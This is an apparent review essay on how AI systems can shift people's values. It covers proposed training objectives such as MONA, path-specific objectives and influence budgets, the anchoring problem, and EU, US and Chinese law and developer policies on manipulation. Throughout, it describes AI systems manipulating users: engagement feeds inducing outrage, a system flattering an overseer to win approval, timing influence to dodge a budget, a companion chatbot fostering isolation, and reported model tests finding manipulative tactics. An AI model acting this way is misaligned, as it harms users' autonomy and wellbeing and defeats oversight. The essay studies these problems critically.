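Privileged reward works well if the designers have picked the right values, but which values are right is in dispute. ParetoUD doesn't require them to pick. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could come to have, a condition the paper calls unambiguous desirability. Among those policies, it chooses one that can't be improved according to one set of values without becoming worse according to another. This protects every possible version of the person, but it also lets any one version, even one that only manipulation would produce, rule out a policy. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

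Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their tiny, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The researchers also assume that designers know exactly how a person's values would change. This strengthens their conclusion, because a person's earlier and later selves still disagree even when the values of both are known. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help their changing friends acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

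### Planning less far ahead

If no objective is safe, developers could limit what a system can do with a flawed one, most simply by shortening the period it plans for. Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of doing so. A system that plans one step ahead can't learn a strategy that needs five steps. It also won't accept an early loss for a later gain, which is why the one-day feed avoided outrage. But it doesn't account for later losses either, so it will use clickbait that a system with a longer planning period would avoid. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to discourage clickbait.

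A short-sighted system is also less useful. A tutor that counted only the next answer would never set a difficult exercise. *MONA* (2025) proposes a way to recover some foresight. The system still optimises one step at a time, but its reward for each step has two parts:

reward = immediate result + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much the step will improve later results. The tutor can earn points for a difficult exercise because a teacher expects it to help later, and an editor could deduct points for clickbait because they expect it to reduce trust. The system has no reason to learn a long strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, since nobody will reward it for the eventual result.

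The method does not solve the problem of actions that win undeserved approval immediately, which its developers consider easier to address. That may be true when the overseer is an independent expert. But if the overseer is the user, the system can win her approval in a single step by flattering her.

### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

A more selective remedy lets the system plan ahead but doesn't reward it for results it gets by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Political beliefs are one of its examples, since it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all.

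An action can affect the reward along several causal paths. A recommendation might earn clicks because it suits the user, or because it changes her so that she clicks more later. A path-specific objective counts the first effect and leaves out the second. To calculate it, designers choose a default action and estimate what the user's values would have been if the system had taken that action. They then score the real action as if she had those values.

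The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as delicate, takes the long path because it scores the short path as if the person were still there. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path, since it is responding to a change it had no incentive to cause.

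That flexibility is usually desirable, but it doesn't prevent the accident described earlier, in which a big news story gives the user a taste for outrage. A path-specific feed that starts from her current values would keep showing her outrage-provoking content, just as the one-day feed did.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a company may fairly win loyalty through good service. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw.

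The method is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people hear arguments from many directions. But they also point out that if the posts that interest someone most happen to radicalise her, a feed designed only to interest her will radicalise her even though it has no incentive to do so.

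The method would also discourage good influence. Much of a music course's value comes from students learning to love music, but a path-specific objective that treated their tastes as delicate would not reward a teaching system for that. The method is also hard to apply in practice. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure path-specific effects without further assumptions, so designers would have to rely on a simulation of how people change.

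### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences, and that this is often harmless or good. They object that ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing. Their alternative lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within five limits, which they call meta-preferences:

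- Inner coherence: it should not set her short-term wants persistently against her goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: it should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

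Bounded influence deals most directly with steering. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. At each time t, the designers compare the preferences they expect the person to have under each:

Δ(t) = distance between expected preferences under π and under π₀

The cumulative budget, B, limits the sum of these distances over the whole period, and the per-step limit, δmax, applies at every moment:

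Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δmax for every t

In the ten-day feed, we can measure the distance at the start of each day as how far her outrage score has risen above 0.5, where it would have stayed with varied posts. The distance is 0 on the first day, 0.05 on the second, and 0.4 on the ninth and tenth, and the total over all ten days is 2.2. If B were 1.0 and δmax were 0.3, ten days of outrage would break both limits.

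The sum counts how far she is from the baseline each day, so a lasting shift uses up more of the budget the earlier it happens. If her new taste persisted, three days of outrage at the start would use 1.2 and exceed the budget. Six days at the end would use only 0.75, and would raise the feed's real-time score from 6.0 to 6.15. A system with a fixed end date could therefore wait until near the end to influence her. A budget that covered every ten-day stretch, including future ones, would make this harder.

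Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but as written it limits her total distance from the baseline at any moment. A shift of 0.3 overnight would pass, while a gradual drift to 0.35 over a week would fail. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each day's preferences with the previous day's. The formula also compares averages, so if a system were equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right, her expected preferences might not move, and the measured influence would be zero.

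Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, so it depends on bounded influence to catch a system that thoroughly changes a person's values. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the size of the budget and the choice of baseline for later research. They haven't tested it on people or in simulation.

### Slowing people down

Designers can also give people a better chance to notice and resist an influence by making a system slightly harder to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of doing this in a chatbot, with 24 people working on short writing tasks. One version made users draft their own answer before it replied. Another answered only with questions, and a third blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once.

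All six obstacles made the task longer and more demanding, and made people feel that the result was more their own. Their effects on what people remembered were mixed. The same obstacle could keep one person involved in the task and hinder another, depending on how they worked. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that a constraint meant to make people think for themselves can also cause needless delay.

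Neither study was about values, and feeling that a text is your own is very different from having your own values. The slanted writing assistants described earlier changed the attitudes of even those people who accepted none of their suggestions, so extra effort may not protect people from a slant they haven't noticed.

Friction may help more if it comes at the right time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people what they think of an AI system's answer when they receive it and again after they have seen its consequences. The woman with the feed might be asked again a month later and shown what she said the first time. She could then compare two of her own judgments, which she can't do under any of the eight objectives. But Kanwal and Tran note that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences.

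### Who chooses the baseline?

Several of these proposals need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing, and admit that this can be hard to define in practice. Farquhar and colleagues let designers simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how people's values usually develop, or hold people's current values fixed. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor.

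The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the feed's owner argues, perhaps correctly, that without its product, users would have joined a rival's feed and ended up scoring outrage at 0.7. Under natural shifts reward, ten days of outrage would then be worth 7.0, and the system would choose it over varied posts, which are worth 6.0.

A feed's owner shouldn't choose the baseline alone if it profits from the shift in users' values. Users could help by saying in advance what they want the feed compared with, though few would know how each alternative would affect them. An outside body could choose for everyone, but it would then have to decide which influences on people's values are normal. Whoever chooses the baseline should do so before the results are in, and should report what a different baseline would have shown.

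Doing nothing isn't neutral either. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention protects people from manipulation, but that it is a poor guide when people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. An addict, for example, may be harmed by what happens without intervention.

### The anchoring problem

A personal adviser faces the same choice between earlier and later values, but it can discuss the choice with the user. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers AI advisers that help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and give advice meant to bring the two closer.

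Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her a meat dish. Her adviser reminds her that she wants to give up meat, and she replies that this isn't who she is. She may be right, because the adviser misunderstood her from the start or because her values have changed since. Or she may still hold her old values and be making excuses for weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia. If the adviser "drops anchor" and holds her to her earlier values, it may block a real change of heart. If it "chases the horizon" and accepts whatever she says now, it may help her betray herself. Lang calls this the anchoring problem.

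A person's choices alone won't settle which values a system should serve. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people in three to five sessions over up to two weeks which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Six of the comparisons were repeated. Even with no AI system trying to influence them, people changed their answers to these about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult.

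Some participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an adviser should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations from data on choices alone and also need to know people's reasons.

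Lang proposes that the adviser ask for them. It would treat the values the user has endorsed on reflection as the default, but let her challenge them. The more sudden, significant and poorly explained a change seemed, the more explanation the adviser would need before updating its model of her. It might ask the vegetarian what she felt when it reminded her of her goal. Feeling that she had betrayed herself would suggest weakness of will, while feeling that the goal was now someone else's would suggest a real change. She could still eat what she liked. If the conversation settled nothing, the adviser would leave its model unchanged and wait.

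This is more sensible than either extreme, but it has drawbacks. Waiting favours the old values, so in doubtful cases the adviser still ends up serving them. People who find it hard to explain themselves would have more trouble convincing it that their values had changed, although a change can be real before anyone can put it into words. Lang's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. An adviser that trusted Huck's considered judgment would have advised him to turn Jim in.

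Lang's three explanations also omit the possibility that the adviser itself changed the user. Lang discusses this danger separately, noting that a user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and then change to fit it. Lang replies that friends and advertisers influence us too, and that users could choose a more restrained adviser. But an adviser that decides which of a user's changes are genuine can hardly be impartial about the ones it caused. To judge those changes, she would need a record of her earlier values that the adviser can't edit, or another person to talk to.

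### Are preferences the wrong target?

All eight objectives assume that a system should satisfy somebody's preferences, but they differ over which preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption, arguing that preferences are not basic because people construct them from their values and reasons. Someone choosing between two jobs may care about both money and time with her family but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. A system that gives each job a single score makes part of the decision for her, because the score depends on how the system weighs money against time.

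We also can't tell from preferences alone whether they deserve to be satisfied, because people may have adapted them to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system could try to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more, which helps when they have made a factual mistake. It doesn't help with Bob and his exercise classes, or with parenthood, where the person may have the facts right both before and after their values change.

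Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social role and that the people they affect agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants, and it helps her understand the options in a hard choice without pretending that one is best. It lets her values grow and change in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them. It would still learn her preferences, but as information about how to help her.

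They point out that developers already do something like this. When evaluators compare two chatbot replies, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they enjoy more. The training is supposed to teach the chatbot a standard, although developers often describe it as learning preferences.

Under this proposal, we would judge the ten-day feed by asking what a good editor owes to readers, rather than which version of the user should score it. An editor who made readers angrier because angry readers come back would be a bad one, even if those readers ended up delighted with the paper. But a good editor could run a series that gave readers a new interest in music. None of the eight objectives directly distinguishes these cases, because they depend on how people score the results and not on how the system got them.

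But the proposal doesn't define its hardest terms. A good assistant is supposed to allow "normatively acceptable" changes and avoid manipulation, but people who disagree about which value changes are legitimate will also disagree about what that requires. In training, developers would probably teach the standard through human judgments, as they do now, and a system can also learn to please the judges instead of meeting the standard.

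Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that optimising preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people can usually say how they would trade quality against cost. Each time someone opens a feed, it only puts posts in order, but she may use it every day for years, and over that time it may affect what she wants from her friends and her work. Whether a task is narrow enough therefore depends on how long people use the system and how much it can change them, as well as on what it does each time.

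## What do laws and developers' rules forbid?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that would let people's values change without manipulating them. But a company has to build one only if a law or its own policy requires it. Lawmakers have borrowed many of their tests for manipulation from consumer protection, where the typical harm is a bad purchase. These tests work less well when technology changes a person's idea of a good life.

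Suppose a companion chatbot, trained to keep users engaged, tells a woman most evenings that it understands her better than her friends do. Nobody at the company planned this. She starts turning down invitations, and after two years she cares much less about friendship than she used to.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July 2026, an amending law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It also added two bans, but these concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*.

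Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, prohibits a system only if it meets all four of the article's conditions. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the European Commission's interpretation of each one, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the conditions mean.

One condition is that somebody has put the system on the market, put it into service or used it. The companion's owner has clearly done at least one of these.

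The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission says subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, and it expressly includes effects on how they form values and opinions. A purposefully manipulative technique is designed, or "objectively" aims, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy. No human needs to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission notes that a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because they win approval in training. It also accepts that a technique can be manipulative when people notice it but can't resist it. The companion's remarks about her friends could well qualify. The owner could defend them as incidental only if it took suitable precautions against significant harm.

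Next, the technique must materially distort behaviour. It has to appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have. A regulator normally asks how an average member of the affected group would respond, but can look at one individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. The effect doesn't need to have happened yet, provided the system is capable of causing it.

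Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up slowly and go unnoticed at first. It tells regulators to consider cumulative effects, the number of people affected, and whether the harm is lasting or reversible.

The guidelines give two examples of companion apps. The first may fall under the ban because it uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. The second is designed to seem human and keeps users more engaged, but it falls outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Many real companion apps probably lie somewhere between the two.

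### How a slow change could escape

The woman's case is difficult because no single decision stands out as impaired. She may have turned down a hundred invitations, and a regulator could pick any of them. But she might have refused the early ones anyway because she was tired or busy. By the time she refused the later ones, her values had changed. Judged by her present values, nothing impaired those decisions, because she knew what she was turning down and chose what she wanted.

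The regulator could answer that her decision wasn't informed, because the Commission says an informed decision requires knowing how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and she didn't know that. Under this reading, the ban could cover many gradual shifts, but no court is bound to accept it.

The requirement of harm is a bigger obstacle. If isolation makes her depressed, the harm is psychological and probably significant. If she is content, it is hard to identify any harm, because the Commission's list doesn't include a change in values. The law would then protect her only if the change harmed her in some other way.

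The regulator would also have to show a plausible link between the companion, her behaviour and the harm. People drift away from friends for many reasons, and the guidelines exclude harm caused by outside events the company couldn't have foreseen or controlled. Without a control group or some other baseline, the company could argue that she drifted away because of her new job.

Some of this gap is deliberate. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers the chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover it. The Act therefore allows a covert engineered update if it causes no significant harm. This is reasonable for smoking, since most users presumably want to quit. It would be more troubling if a company covertly made its users more ambitious or more religious without measurably harming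 them.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission warns that systems designed to keep children dependent could help shape their values and beliefs, so this provision suits value shifts in children better than Article 5(1)(a) does.

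It wouldn't protect the woman if loneliness were her only vulnerability. The Commission says loneliness isn't covered, because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it might still break Article 5(1)(a).

Xu and colleagues criticise this approach. They argue that a list of vulnerable groups can never be complete and that vulnerability changes with circumstances. A divorce or a diagnosis, for example, can make a secure person vulnerable within months. They want regulators and designers to look at the situation a conversation has created, such as growing exclusivity, and to treat group membership as only one clue. They concede that age still has to count, because children's expectations of relationships may be changing without any sign of it in the conversation, and a system that relied on warning signs would miss this change.

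Assessing situations would suit the lonely woman better, but it would require a good deal of surveillance. Companies can check a user's age once, but they would have to monitor her relationship with the companion continuously.

### Rules about design

Other European rules cover product design. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which is already in force, bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, such as by hiding the cancel button. It barely addresses what a chatbot tells its users, and a companion app may not count as an online platform. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the wider risks created by their design, including their recommender systems. In July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the Act, as Fakti.bg's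 *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports.

EUobserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* argues that proving manipulation takes years, during which companies introduce new manipulative features faster than regulators can deal with the old ones.

The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, is partly meant to avoid this problem. It would ban manipulative interfaces in general and list specific practices that are always unfair. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) reports that Article 17 would also let adults switch off features that encourage excessive use, including autoplay, rewards for frequent use and "features simulating interpersonal relations". Companies could not offer such features to minors.

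A breach of the design rules would be unfair in itself. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, an authority wouldn't need to show that the feature was likely to distort anyone's decision. This would remove the hardest step in the woman's case. A court or regulator could also order a company to produce evidence of how a practice works and how it affects people, which outsiders can rarely determine themselves.

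But the switch would help her only if she used it. Several members of the European Parliament object to relying on an opt-out, and in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak calls it a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until a user asks for them. Their version seems to protect better against value shifts, because a new user would choose with her earlier values, while someone who has come to prefer the companion to her friends has little reason to turn the features off.

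The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is the proposal that comes closest to addressing the problem of gradual change, but it would protect only children. Under Article 14, AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains why this is new: a companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed her and promise always to be there. Each message is harmless alone, but months of them may lead her to rely on the companion instead of on people.

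Companies would have to test for this risk before release, and all but the smallest would have to monitor it afterwards. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover.

Roeingh sees two difficulties. First, the proposal would generally stop a chatbot from using what a minor said in earlier conversations. This would weaken the impression that the chatbot knows her, but it also needs to remember if she talked about suicide the night before, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. Second, Article 14 doesn't expressly mention training. A company could remove every feature designed to create a bond and still release a model that creates one, because a model can learn to be agreeable and affectionate from the way its developer rewards it.

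Both proposals still have to go through the European Parliament and the Council, where their wording may change.

### The United States and China

American federal law relies on a more general rule, the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive and unfair commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The law works well against obstructive design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

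It works less well for the woman. The companion may not have told her anything false, and under Federal Trade Commission policy since 1980, emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair.

New York and California have laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires a procedure for suicidal users, but it requires the three-hourly reminders only for users the operator knows are minors, and those reminders must also suggest taking a break. People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue.

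An early version of the California bill would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, the schedule that kept Skinner's pigeons pecking. Legislators removed this restriction before the bill passed. The remaining provisions mostly deal with crises and with people mistaking a machine for a person. The woman in the example knows that her companion is software, so reminding her would probably change little.

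In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like interactive AI that address dependence more directly. Providers could not design a service to replace users' social relationships, control users psychologically or get them addicted. They would have to assess how dependent users were becoming, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. These rules would come closer to covering the woman's case than the American laws do. But the draft also called for training data that reflects "core socialist values", which suggests that the government wants to steer users' values itself.

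### A right against manipulation

Some scholars would start from a person's rights instead of a list of practices. Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation, but he recognises that a general right could be vague and far too broad, because people manipulate each other in small ways all the time. He therefore suggests first banning particular practices, such as hidden fees. That is practical, but such a list is very unlikely to cover a slow change in values.

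Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, has worked on a right to mental integrity, meaning a right against significant interference with one's mind without consent. One argument for this right is that the law forbids strangers to interfere with a person's body even when they do no lasting damage, and it is hard to see why the mind should have less protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already mentions mental integrity alongside physical integrity, but it doesn't define what counts as interference.

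This right fits the woman's case better than the AI Act does. She would have to show that the companion interfered with her mind, but not identify a bad decision or show that she was worse off. The comparison with the body is strained, though, because most people go through a day without a stranger touching them, while almost every conversation affects their thoughts without anyone asking for consent first. A workable right would have to exclude ordinary influence, which brings back the philosophers' dispute about what manipulation is.

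Another objection to banning manipulation is that a ban could restrict free expression. Sermons and novels change people's values, often by working on their feelings, and a law that punished them would be intolerable. American courts are especially protective of speech, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. It is less clear whether a chatbot's words have the same protection. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida heard a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI companion. The judge declined, at that early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

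Even if an AI companion's words count as speech, governments can regulate some of what surrounds them, such as how easily people can leave. But the companion's design can't be cleanly separated from its words when the design consists of training it to say certain things. Users also have an interest in hearing those words, and some would resent a government deciding that their companion was too affectionate.

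Vague rules make it hard for companies to know what they may build. In its paper *The Digital Fairness Act*, the trade association techUK calls the proposal's general definition of manipulative design "somewhat vague" and notes that the list of banned practices is there to make up for this. The Commission could add to the list as new tricks appear. A list is easier to obey and enforce than a general definition, but companies can design around it, so it seems sensible to have both.

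### What developers promise

Developers' rules are in some ways stricter than the law, since they apply even when nobody suffers significant harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency. It includes a test similar to disclosure: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It also permits users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. That is a good rule for someone who wants code written and doesn't want to learn programming, but it has the familiar weakness that what a user would endorse on reflection may have changed.

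OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, forbids a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, including by selective emphasis. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, under which its models should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The companion in the example would break these rules, whether or not it broke any law.

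Developers also publish separate frameworks that list the severe risks they will test for before releasing a model. They have disagreed about whether to include manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked risks. A model at the highest risk level would be able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three categories.

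In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk must be severe and measurable, among other criteria, and its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual change in many people's values is not instantaneous, and we might not know for years whether it can be remedied. There is a case for limiting such a framework to sudden catastrophes, but rules of conduct don't commit a company to withhold a model that turns out to be too persuasive.

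Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It defined the danger level as a model that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro by Akbulut and colleagues is part of the same line of work. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's comparable policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for manipulation.

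The EU has narrowed these differences. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models, and all three companies signed. But the code is about manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers. A companion that slowly changes its users one at a time might qualify if it has enough users, though the drafters don't seem to have had that case in mind.

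None of these documents shows how the models actually behave. In Akbulut and colleagues' tests, Gemini used some manipulative tactics without being told to, and Sharma and colleagues found Claude condemning users' partners. GPT-5.1 often recommended payday lenders in Wu and colleagues' trials, but it was following a business's instructions to favour sponsors. Developers' rules have to specify how far a model should follow such instructions.

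Published rules make an auditor's findings easier to use. An auditor who finds an AI companion disparaging its user's friends can compare that with what the company promised, and in the United States a promise that misleads customers may be a deceptive practice. The auditor still has to look at long conversations, because a companion that makes one slightly possessive remark a week would pass almost any test that checks replies one at a time.
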